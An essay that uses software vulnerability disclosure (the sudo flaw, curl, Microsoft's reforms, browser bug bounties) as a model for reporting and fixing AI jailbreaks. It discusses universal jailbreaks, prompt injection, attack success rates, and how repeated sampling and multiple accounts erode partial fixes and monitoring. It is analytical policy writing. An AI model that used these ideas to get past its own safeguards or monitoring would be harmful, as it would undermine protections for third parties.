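# Who finds flaws and who fixes them: software vulnerability disclosure as a model for AI jailbreaks

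## How software flaws are found and fixed, and how a jailbreak differs from a bug

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the maker of a product, and eventually the public, about a security flaw in it. The practice developed around software. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in software that an attacker can use to break its security, and an *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses one. The *vendor*, the company or project that makes and maintains the software, removes the weakness with a *patch*. A flaw is a *zero-day* until a patch exists, whether or not the vendor knows about it. Many reports come from *independent researchers*, people who look for flaws in a product without working for its maker.

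A researcher who finds a flaw can publish the details without waiting for the vendor (*full disclosure*), or tell the vendor first and publish after a patch or an agreed deadline (*coordinated disclosure*). Governments prefer coordinated disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a coordinated process.

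Outsiders now report another kind of flaw to AI *developers*, the companies that train and deploy AI models. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes jailbreak reports through HackerOne, the same platform that the software project curl uses for bug reports. But the procedure behind that platform relies on assumptions about flaws that are true of most bugs and only partly true of jailbreaks.

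### One flaw in sudo, from report to installation

Sudo is a Linux utility that lets permitted users run commands with administrator powers. Rich Mirch, a researcher at the security firm Stratascale, went through its rarely used options and found one that let any local user take over the machine, even without permission to use sudo. *Vulnerability advisory* (Mirch, 2025) gives a dated log of what followed.

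He wrote to Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, on 1 April 2025, and Miller acknowledged the report two days later, after a reminder. The next step is triage, in which the vendor works out whether a report is true and how urgent it is. Most reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fail at this step. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), on lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, counts almost 600 reports in six years. The curl team confirmed about eighty vulnerabilities over roughly the last five of those years and rated only two of them above medium severity.

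Mirch's report survived, and on 8 April the flaw received the number CVE-2025-32463. *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities. *CVSS* is the common scale for their severity, although curl's maintainers consider it broken and rate their flaws in plain words, from low to critical. MITRE manages the CVE numbers, but it lets many vendors assign their own and makes the final decision in disputes. According to daniel.haxx.se's *A CVE dispute* (2026), a reporter contested curl's refusal to number an issue, and MITRE ruled in June 2026 that the issue was not a vulnerability, after asking curl again for its reasons in May and June.

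The sudo patch took longer to arrive than the flaw's CVE number. Mirch asked for news four times before Miller proposed a patch on 9 June, and Mirch confirmed the next day that it worked. Throughout, the flaw was under *embargo*, meaning that those who knew of it kept it from the public. The distributors who package sudo for their own versions of Linux were told only in the last week, when the patch went to their mailing list on 23 June. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32463 sudo* (2025), one distributor's internal ticket, dates from the following day and carries a deadline of 30 June. The list accepts no embargo longer than seven days, according to curl's disclosure policy. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-standing go-between for researchers and vendors, explains in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* that every extra party and every extra week makes a leak more likely, and that somebody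 else can find the same flaw.

On 30 June, ninety days after the first message, Mirch published details of the flaw and Miller (2025), in *CVE-2025-32463*, listed the versions to replace. A patch protects only the machines on which someone installs it, and that can take a long time. Debian's tracking page for a recent curl flaw, *CVE-2026-18924*, lists the newer packages as fixed and those in two older releases as still vulnerable. Attackers also read advisories. MITRE's *CVE-2025-32463* records that on 29 September 2025, three months after the patch, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the sudo flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. The catalogue entry, as GCVE reproduces it, set 20 October as the deadline to apply the fix or stop using the product.

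The people involved in a disclosure want different things. Mirch got public credit, and Stratascale got an advisory that ends by inviting readers to contact its sales team. Other finders want money. Some projects offer a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports, though curl does not. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* warns maintainers that finders also have incentives not to report, sometimes including money. Some finders care more about avoiding a lawsuit than about being paid, so a vendor may offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Distributors want a few days to prepare their packages before the flaw is made public, and administrators want it fixed without breaking anything that works.

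Four questions take a case like this apart, and they fit an AI model as readily as sudo:

1. Who finds the flaw?
2. Who can fix it?
3. What makes them fix it?
4. How can anyone else tell that it is fixed?

An outsider found the sudo flaw, the maintainer, Miller, could fix it, and every administrator then had to install the fix. It is less clear why Miller fixed it. In the log, the researcher kept asking but made no threat and gave no publication date until a patch existed, though both men knew he could publish. Anyone can check the fix by installing the new version and running the published exploit against it.

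### What a jailbreak gets past

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack. Anthropic describes four layers of safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Access controls limit who can use what. Safety training teaches the model to refuse. *Safety classifiers*, smaller models that check inputs or outputs, block those they classify as harmful. Offline monitoring searches past use for patterns of misuse. A classifier may still stop a prompt that defeats the safety training. To test the safeguards, developers hire or invite people for *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system with permission in order to find its flaws.

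Classifiers complicate the question of what counts as a break-in. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably benign, a buffer it calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a user into that margin and no further. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous output. A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works across many different forbidden requests, and it is the kind developers fear most, since an attacker who needs help with every step of a long project has to find it only once. (Anthropic and its partners have also drafted a numerical severity scale.)

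The finder and the developer can disagree about all this. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. MITRE was there to settle the curl dispute, but no one had that role in this one.

People often confuse jailbreaks with *prompt injection*, which is text planted in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes it act against its user's wishes. The user is the victim of a prompt injection, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and any harm falls on third parties. Prompt injection is therefore more like an ordinary vulnerability, at least in terms of motives, because paying customers suffer from it and will press for a fix, whereas a customer who jailbreaks a model on purpose has got what they wanted.

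### Six points of comparison

| | Software vulnerability | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Can others reproduce it? | Usually, on any affected version | At some rate, which depends on settings and on who judges |
| Can anyone locate the cause? | Often, down to a few lines of code | Rarely |
| Can anyone verify the fix? | Yes, by running the exploit again | Only by estimating a new rate |
| What does the fix cost? | Usually little | Wrongly refused requests, extra computing |
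| Who installs it? | Users and administrators, over months | The developer, on its own servers |
| Are rival products affected? | If they share the code | Often, to very different degrees |

Reproducing the sudo flaw takes one run on an affected machine. A language model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a prompt and then answer the same prompt a minute later. Cattell and colleagues observe that such models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Researchers therefore report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack gets the forbidden result. Measuring this rate requires someone to decide which responses count as successes.

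That decision can matter more than anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight techniques on three small models that anyone can download. One technique succeeded in 96% of cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When a larger model graded the same technique's replies for specific and convincing content, the figure was 2.7%. The researchers also looked at 50 replies from one of the three models and found that 31 merely restated the request. A developer who receives a jailbreak report has to decide what counts as a success before triage can begin.

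The cause of a jailbreak is also harder to find. Mirch traced the sudo flaw to a change in version 1.9.14, released in June 2023, which let everybody work out whether they were exposed. Miller listed versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17 as affected, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32463* marks the sudo package in Enterprise Linux 7, 8 and 9 as not affected. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) explain in *Securing AI* that a machine learning model rarely has a local mistake to correct, because it is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's code. The developer has to build around the weakness with more training or another classifier.

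Anthropic's response to a reported bypass of Fable 5 is an example of such a fix. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. That success rate is good for a model, whereas a sudo patch that stopped an exploit only 99% of the time would still be considered flawed. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that an earlier generation of classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the updated version led to a 0.38% increase in refusal rates and needed moderate extra computing. The side effects of defences used to be far greater, if such different systems can be compared. Lohn and Hoffman cite a contest for hardening image classifiers in which the winning entry's accuracy dropped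 from 79% to 62%, and attackers could still fool it more than half the time. They add that a defence against one type of attack can open the way to another.

Software fixes can also have drawbacks. The sudo patch marked the affected option for later removal, and the repairs for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, slowed machines down. But an administrator can see what changed. Cattell and colleagues note that someone who uses a model over the internet generally cannot tell which version is answering. After a fix, that person also has no way to reproduce the problem, and a failed attempt may mean either that the fix works or that the attempt was unlucky.

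Fixes for jailbreaks are easier to install than software patches when the model is a large hosted one. The developer changes its own servers and everyone has the new safeguard at once, whereas attackers had months to exploit unpatched copies of sudo. This is the opposite of what Lohn and Hoffman expected. They thought responsibility would shift from vendors towards users, partly because they pictured models tailored to each user. The exception is a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) are free to download, because the developer can't recall those copies.

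Flaws that also affect rival products are a worse problem with jailbreaks than with bugs. The sudo flaw was confined to sudo, whichever system shipped it. The same jailbreak can work on models built by different companies. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* made this claim in its title in 2023, and Willison (2026), commenting on Fable 5, still wondered whether Anthropic had ever successfully dealt with that class of attack. But it is hard to predict how well a technique will transfer. Under their stricter grading, Nguyen and colleagues found one that worked on every request with one model, on 36% with another and on 22% with a third. Another technique scored 64%, 46% and zero. So someone who reports a jailbreak to one developer may or may not have found a flaw in several others' products, and an embargo that ends with the first developer's fix could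 expose the rest.

### What repeated attempts do to a partial fix

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, a thousand attempts succeed at least once with probability 63%. If the developer ships a fix that cuts $p$ tenfold, to 0.01%, that probability falls to 9.5%, but ten thousand attempts bring it back to 63%. When $p$ is small, only the product of $p$ and $n$ matters much, so after the fix the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how much effort each attempt takes, and software can send requests by the thousand. By contrast, repeating an attack against the sudo patch doesn't help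 the attacker, even after a million attempts.

The effect appears even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. None succeeded when the model gave one answer per request, but when it gave a hundred, half of the requests got at least one answer that the stricter grading counted as a success. I would not apply the 50% figure to current models, because Llama 2-7B is old, some of the hundred answers were incoherent, and an automated judge has more chances to make a mistake when it grades a hundred answers per request.

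The formula also needs correcting in several places. Requests differ in difficulty, so there is no single $p$. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance vary from request to request according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $n$ the share of requests that yield at least once is then approximately

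$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Take $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, values from one of their simulations. The average chance per attempt is 9%, and if every request had exactly that chance, a hundred attempts would break practically all of them. In the mixture a hundred attempts break about 74% and a thousand about 89%, because some requests hardly ever give way. Feng and colleagues could predict the result of a thousand attempts from a hundred with an average error of under two points, against twelve for the baseline. They also found that a single-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly: on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, a technique that was weaker on the first try had overtaken its rival by the fifteenth.

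Attempts are not independent either. An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts will do better than the formula predicts, while one who faces a classifier that recognises the subject every time will do worse and may never succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a request as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed. The probability is then $p^k$, which falls as $k$ grows, so a jailbreak that works half the time passes a test of five attempts in only about 3% of cases. This measure suits an attacker who needs a jailbreak to work reliably, but the original formula is the right one for an attacker who needs a single dangerous answer.

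The most important correction is that developers can notice a thousand failed attempts. Suppose monitoring catches 1% of failures and the developer closes the account each time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.1%, the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account, no matter how many attempts they are willing to make. The tenfold fix cuts that to about 1%, so monitoring restores most of the value that the partial fix lost to repeated attempts. But an attacker who opens ten accounts raises the chance back to roughly 9%, so the strength of the fix depends on how hard it is to get a new account.

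## Full disclosure and Microsoft: what publishing flaws did to a vendor, and what publishing jailbreaks does

Todd Miller fixed the sudo flaw without anyone threatening to publish it. In the 1990s many researchers thought vendors would fix very little without that threat, so they began publishing flaws to force fixes. Microsoft is the usual example of a vendor that reformed under this pressure. How much of the reform came from publication is less clear, and this matters for jailbreaks because people now publish those too.

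### From CERT/CC to the first deadlines

CERT/CC has taken vulnerability reports since 1988, the year the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. It passed each report to the vendor and published an advisory, usually once a patch existed. For its first decade it set no deadline, so a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by doing nothing. Researchers complained that vendors did this, ignoring some reports and dismissing the flaws in others as merely theoretical. L0pht, a hacker group in Boston, mocked that dismissal in its motto, "making the theoretical practical since 1992".

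Subscribers to Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, posted flaws in full, sometimes with exploit code and often before a patch existed. Both administrators and attackers read the list. Its defenders argued that administrators who know of a flaw can switch off the affected program, and that a vendor whose customers know of it has a reason to fix it quickly. Some vendors responded with legal threats. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened to sue SnoSoft, a group of researchers, under US copyright law after exploit code for HP's Tru64 operating system appeared online, but it backed down within days.

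The first written deadlines date from around 2000. A researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy drew up a policy that gave a vendor five working days to answer a report and treated silence as permission to publish. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Google's later 90-day limit follows the same principle. A deadline still keeps a flaw secret for a while, but the vendor no longer decides for how long.

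### What changed Microsoft

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, and Nimda followed in September. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed the people who published exploits. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) named five worms from the past year and wrote that the worms' creators had needed help and the security community had given it to them. According to a passage reproduced in a University of Fribourg archive, every one of the worms used flaws for which step-by-step instructions had been widely published.

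The essay was poorly received. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames the Messengers* (2001) drew more than 700 comments, and eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft's security team of being unable to admit its mistakes. Culp's argument also had a gap. Microsoft had released a patch for the Code Red flaw about a month before the worm appeared, so the worm spread among customers who had not installed it. Keeping the exploit details quiet might have delayed Code Red, but it wouldn't have patched those servers. And two of his five worms, Ramen and Lion, attacked Linux machines, so Microsoft's handling of reports was irrelevant to them.

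Culp had urged computer users to insist that the security community protect them. Many customers turned against Microsoft instead. Within days of Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for an alternative to Microsoft's web server. In October Microsoft started a Strategic Technology Protection Program, though one commentator warned that it would take time to become fully operational. In November the company held a forum on trusted computing, where Mundie (2001, *Speech Transcript*) spoke for the company.

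The larger change began in January 2002, when Bill Gates sent all staff a memo telling them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Windows developers then stopped most new work for about two months to take security training and review old code. In October 2003, after two more damaging worms, Microsoft moved most of its patches to a fixed monthly date so administrators could plan for them. In 2004 it made a secure development process compulsory for its main products, with security checks at the design stage and a final review before release.

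Disclosure alone does not seem to explain these changes. Bugtraq had been publishing flaws for eight years before the memo, and Microsoft had patched many of them without reorganising its engineering. The size of customers' losses and their willingness to talk about leaving were new in 2001. The monthly schedule also suggests that Microsoft was responding to customers, because it made patches much easier to install but did not speed up the writing of them. Disclosure still contributed, since customers could judge Microsoft's record only because the flaws were public. If Culp was right about the published instructions, disclosure also helped to cause the worms that led Microsoft to change. With one company and no comparison, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

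### What a deadline is supposed to do

Arora, Telang and Xu, economists who studied disclosure policy, modelled the choice of a deadline in 2004. A simplified version is enough to show the trade-off. A body such as CERT/CC announces that it will publish $T$ days after the report. The vendor then chooses the day $\tau$ on which it ships a patch. Its development cost $C(\tau)$ falls as $\tau$ grows, since rushing is expensive. While the flaw is secret, users lose an amount $a$ per day to attackers who have found it on their own. Once it is public they lose a larger amount $b$ per day until the patch arrives. Their total loss is

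$$L(\tau,T)=\begin{cases} a\tau & \text{if } \tau\le T\\ aT+b(\tau-T) & \text{if } \tau>T.\end{cases}$$

Society bears $C(\tau)+L(\tau,T)$, but the vendor bears only $C(\tau)+\lambda L(\tau,T)$, where $\lambda$ is the share of users' losses that falls on the vendor, for instance through lost sales. Since $\lambda$ is normally below 1, a vendor left to itself patches later than is best for society.

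As an invented example, let $C(\tau)=3600/\tau$, $a=1$, $b=4$ and $\lambda=1/4$. If the flaw stays secret, the vendor does best to patch on day 120, and the total cost to society is 150. Patching on day 60 would minimize the cost to society, at 120. A 60-day deadline achieves this, because each further day of delay would cost the vendor more than it saves. Publishing on the first day also brings the patch forward from day 120 to day 60, but users are exposed to a public flaw until then, and the total cost is 300, twice that of secrecy.

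*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) summarises the full model, which similarly concludes that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best and that a planner can shorten the window to hurry the vendor. This result depends on $\lambda$ and on the gap between $a$ and $b$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the vendor has no reason to patch at any date, and publication only adds to users' losses.

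### Does publication speed up patches, and does it bring attacks?

Two studies from the same group provide evidence on these quantities. The first, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to test whether vendors respond to disclosure. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than mild ones and were slower with flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed code. In the model's terms, $\lambda$ was well above zero. Separate evidence supports one explanation for this response. Telang and Wattal found in 2005 that software firms lost market value when someone disclosed a flaw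 in their products.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on evidence in software engineering, challenged the belief that publicity hurries vendors. It plotted how long flaws from the group's dataset stayed unpatched, with separate curves for public and private disclosures. A raw plot and a regression can disagree because finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish. If they go public mainly when a vendor has ignored them, the published flaws will belong to the slowest vendors, and publicity will look useless even where it helps. A regression can correct for recorded differences, such as severity, but hardly for how a vendor responded to finders. The 29-day figure is best taken as a sign that pressure had a real effect in the early 2000s, though the size of that effect is less certain.

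In the second study, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang tested whether disclosure leads to attacks. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate traffic that could be confused with attacks. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. At any time, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. They estimated in several ways how attacks changed when a flaw moved from one state to another. The table gives the change in attacks per machine per day.

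| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw | Patching a secret flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing average changes | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| Regression that follows each flaw | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Regression that adds time since publication and patch | Sharp rise, then decline | About −31 | Spike, then decline |

In the middle column, patching a flaw that is already public either reduces attacks or increases them, depending on the method. The figure of 31 is also hard to take literally, because published flaws attracted on average fewer than one attack per machine per day. These problems probably arise because the data contain few relevant cases. The number of published but unpatched flaws stayed between 78 and 80, while secret ones fell from 38 to 5 and patched ones rose from 210 to 244, so most of the flaws that changed state seem to have gone straight from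 secret to patched. Also, only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks.

The last column is more believable, since all three methods agree on the direction. A patch for a secret flaw shows attackers where to look, and many users are slow to install it. The timing of attacks supports this explanation, since attackers took an average of 40 days to first try exploiting a flaw published without a patch, but only 16 days when the patch came out at the same time. So for software, releasing a fix causes some of the harm of disclosure, even if the finder keeps the details private.

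The later paper *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full and limited disclosure of flaws. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, but it left the total volume of attacks unchanged. If that is right, early publication mostly shifts attacks to the first weeks, when defenders are least ready. A vendor that patches quickly can offset some of this, but only for users who install the patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an industry study in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of fifteen months.

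### Six Windows flaws without warning

Microsoft faced full disclosure again in the spring of 2026, when a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse, or Chaotic Eclipse, published working exploit code for six unpatched Windows flaws within about six weeks. Some were in Defender, Windows' built-in security program, and one defeated BitLocker, its disk encryption. Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress confirmed attacks using at least three of the flaws within days of release.

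Microsoft says nobody had reported any of the six through its official channels (Lyons, 2026, *Microsoft 0-day feud escalates as researcher threatens another exploit dump*). The researcher says Microsoft had ignored them first (Paganini, 2026, *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It*). Both accounts can be true if the earlier quarrel was about something else. Aviatrix, a security vendor, says Microsoft also threatened legal action through its Digital Crimes Unit, but Microsoft told Computer Weekly that it would accept reports from anyone, "regardless of past interactions or reputation".

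The pressure worked unevenly. Microsoft patched the first flaw, BlueHammer, and credited two other researchers for it, which suggests they had found it independently. The second, RedSun, stayed unpatched for about six weeks while attackers were using it, according to the blog HackingPassion. Microsoft then released a fix on 21 May, outside its monthly schedule. Microsoft thought it had already fixed a third, MiniPlasma. *Microsoft patches 0-day disclosed by researcher it feuded with* attributes that flaw to an incomplete earlier patch or a later change that undid the patch. For the BitLocker flaw, customers at first got only instructions for protecting themselves manually. Microsoft might have fixed some of these flaws just as quickly after a private report, so the fixes alone don't prove that publication sped them up.

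Microsoft's monthly patch schedule, adopted in 2003, also let the researcher plan when to publish. Aviatrix notes that the releases came immediately after the monthly patches, when customers could expect to wait longest for the next ones, and counts eight flaws by June. Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) describes another Defender exploit that appeared right after the June patches, and a promise of more on the July patch date. That timing is hard to reconcile with a wish for fast fixes. Barracuda's *Nightmare-Eclipse* (2026) calls the researcher a malicious actor and rejects the label of whistleblower. Someone who wanted the flaws fixed could have set a deadline, as CERT/CC had done in 2000, and still been able to threaten publication.

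### Publishing a jailbreak

Publishing a flaw can push a vendor to act if the vendor can fix it and someone punishes the vendor for failing to. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) believe that AI developers meet the first condition, since a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. Rich Barton-Cooper works at the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

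The dispute is partly about what counts as a fix. A developer can often block the reported technique quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but an attacker may find a variant that gets through. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If publishing a technique were enough to make developers block it, that search should have found far fewer. But the same approach did not produce such a result for the other two models, so some developers may have made more progress.

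The second condition is weaker for jailbreaks, because they mostly harm third parties, who aren't customers and so can't switch to a competitor. The developer's customers are more likely to notice the fix, since a stricter classifier refuses more of their harmless requests. The market rewards a vendor at least a little for patching ordinary software, but it may punish a developer for fixing a jailbreak. In the deadline model, $\lambda$ is therefore low and the cost of patching is higher, and both delay the fix.

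Private reports don't reliably get a developer's attention. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of severe failures that included help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers might stay silent for fear of lawsuits, since a record of known risks could later help someone prove negligence. If so, publication has an advantage over a private report, because the developer can hardly claim afterwards that it didn't know. Governments can also apply pressure. Anthropic opened an unusually permissive channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks after the US government had reportedly stepped in over Fable 5, but its programme for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons stayed closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since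 the danger from chemical and biological jailbreaks is no smaller.

Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has acted is also riskier than publishing most software flaws. In the honeypot study, attackers took weeks to first try to exploit a published flaw. Anyone who reads a full description of a jailbreak can try it that day, and the people in danger can't switch anything off while they wait for a fix. After a fix, publishing a jailbreak is less risky than publishing most software flaws, because a hosted model leaves no unpatched machines to attack. Publication is then fairly safe if the fix is thorough and the technique doesn't work on rival models or on models that people have downloaded.

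The best-known publisher of jailbreaks goes by Pliny the Liberator. He usually posts a jailbreak on the social network X soon after a developer releases a new model. In May 2024 he put a jailbroken version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's platform for customised chatbots, and OpenAI soon removed it. Removing one chatbot is a much smaller step than fixing the weakness behind it, and he says he has since jailbroken the models that followed. This may be partly because each new model is a new target, so his record doesn't show that developers ignored what he published. But it also doesn't show any developer responding with a change like Microsoft's reorganisation.

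In July 2026 he departed from his usual practice and said he was withholding a technique, which he called nearly unpatchable. Nobody else can test that claim while he withholds the technique. "Unpatchable" might also mean only that a patch would block more harmless requests than a developer would accept.

If he is right, the deadline model supports his decision. Suppose that even the best available fix leaves a fraction $r$ of the harm in place. After the patch, a published technique still causes a loss of $rb$ per day, compared with $ra$ if it had stayed secret, so publication adds $r(b-a)$ to the loss for every further day that the technique works. With the earlier invented numbers and $r$ at 0.9, that is 2.7 per day, nearly three times what users were losing to the secret flaw before publication. The developer also has less reason to hurry, because shipping the patch a day sooner prevents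 only a tenth of that day's harm. Under instant disclosure it would ship the patch around day 190, whereas it would have shipped a complete one on day 60.

If he is wrong and a developer could block the technique with little effort, withholding it is the worse choice, unless he tells the developer privately. Someone else may find it, and the developer wouldn't know that a fix was needed.

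## Bounties for software bugs: what Chrome, Firefox and their successors paid for

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on a vendor only after somebody has found it. A bug bounty is meant to get more people to look for flaws and report them to the vendor first. Netscape offered an early one in 1995 for its Navigator browser. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has paid for flaws since 2004, and Google began paying for flaws in Chrome in 2010. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, opened its platform in 2013. The US Defense Department announced its own bounty programme in March 2016.

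### What the two sides agree to

A bounty works like a contract that the vendor writes and the finder accepts by sending a report. The scope lists the products and kinds of flaw that the vendor will pay for. Google has separate programmes for Chrome, Android and open-source software, each with its own rewards. Eligibility rules govern who can take part and how they must behave. Mozilla excludes people on US sanctions lists and forbids finders to exploit a flaw for their own gain. Finders must also allow "a reasonable amount of time" for a fix before they tell any third party, so they give up the threat of immediate publication. That clause sets Mozilla no deadline.

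Google's security engineers then triage each report by assessing its quality, severity and impact, as Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Most reports lead to no bug. The engineers merge bugs that have the same underlying cause, and a finder who reports a known flaw usually gets nothing, however much work they did. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined valid security reports up to September 2022. They found that 15% of those for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 21% of those for Firefox were duplicates.

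Google's price tables list a maximum for each kind of flaw, based partly on how important the affected product is. Reviewers then decide the amount, adding money for a good report and deducting some if the attack works only under narrow conditions. The vendor therefore controls how much it pays, and a finder who disagrees can do little except complain or take the next flaw elsewhere.

So a bounty affects who finds a flaw more than it affects the vendor's incentive to fix it. But a vendor that has paid for a report can hardly dismiss the flaw as theoretical, which L0pht accused vendors of doing in the 1990s.

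### Three years of Chrome and Firefox

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) is the standard study of what a vendor gets for its money. It covers about three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. The table combines its results with details that SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* took from the full paper.

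| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Payment per flaw | Mostly $500 or $1,000, up to $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |
| Average cost per day | $485 | $658 |

The researchers estimated that one employee on a browser security team costs about $500 per day, assuming a salary of $100,000 and 50% in overheads. That total of $150,000 a year is closer to $411 per calendar day. Even at the lower figure, each programme cost less than two employees and supplied about a quarter of the flaws that the vendor patched.

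SecurityWeek describes bounties as anywhere from two to hundreds of times as cost-effective as hiring, but the Chrome figures suggest an advantage near the bottom of that range. Google paid 371 bounties, totaling about $400,000, for flaws in the stable releases that ordinary users run, or about $1,080 per flaw. Its most prolific employee found 263 vulnerabilities. If that took three years at $150,000 a year, each one cost about $1,710, or 1.6 times as much. The cost per flaw would be higher for a typical employee. But the bounty totals leave out the cost of staff who sort the reports, and employees in security teams do more than look for flaws.

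Google also learned of more than two and a half times as many flaws as Mozilla for nearly the same money. Its large top prizes may have attracted people while the typical payment stayed low. But the browsers differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pay scale. For example, Firefox had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to its architecture.

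Outsiders also found different kinds of flaws than staff did. In the larger dataset that Atefi and colleagues assembled, outsiders filed 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. Chromium's own staff most often reported code that accessed memory outside its allotted block, whereas outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the program had released it. If outsiders had mostly duplicated the staff's work, hiring more staff might have been simpler. The Chromium flaws known to have been used in attacks differed again, though there were only 37 of them. All 37 affected stable releases, compared with 79% of the outsiders' reports.

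Browsers are unusually prominent products, and Finifter and colleagues warned that a bounty works less well for software that few researchers care about. Sridhar and Ng (2021) later analysed data from HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes and employed Ng, and found evidence that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types.

### Why a programme needs new people

Most people who received a reward from Chrome or Firefox received only one. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, based on 35 public programmes on HackerOne. They think each researcher has a particular mix of skills and habits, so once someone has found the flaws that suit them, finding another gets much harder. A newcomer can still find flaws the first person would miss.

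They estimated how the expected payoff changes as a researcher finds more flaws in one programme. Let $k$ be the rank of a find, so that $k=10$ is the tenth. The frequency $P_k$ of finds at that rank falls as the cumulative reward $R_k$ grows:

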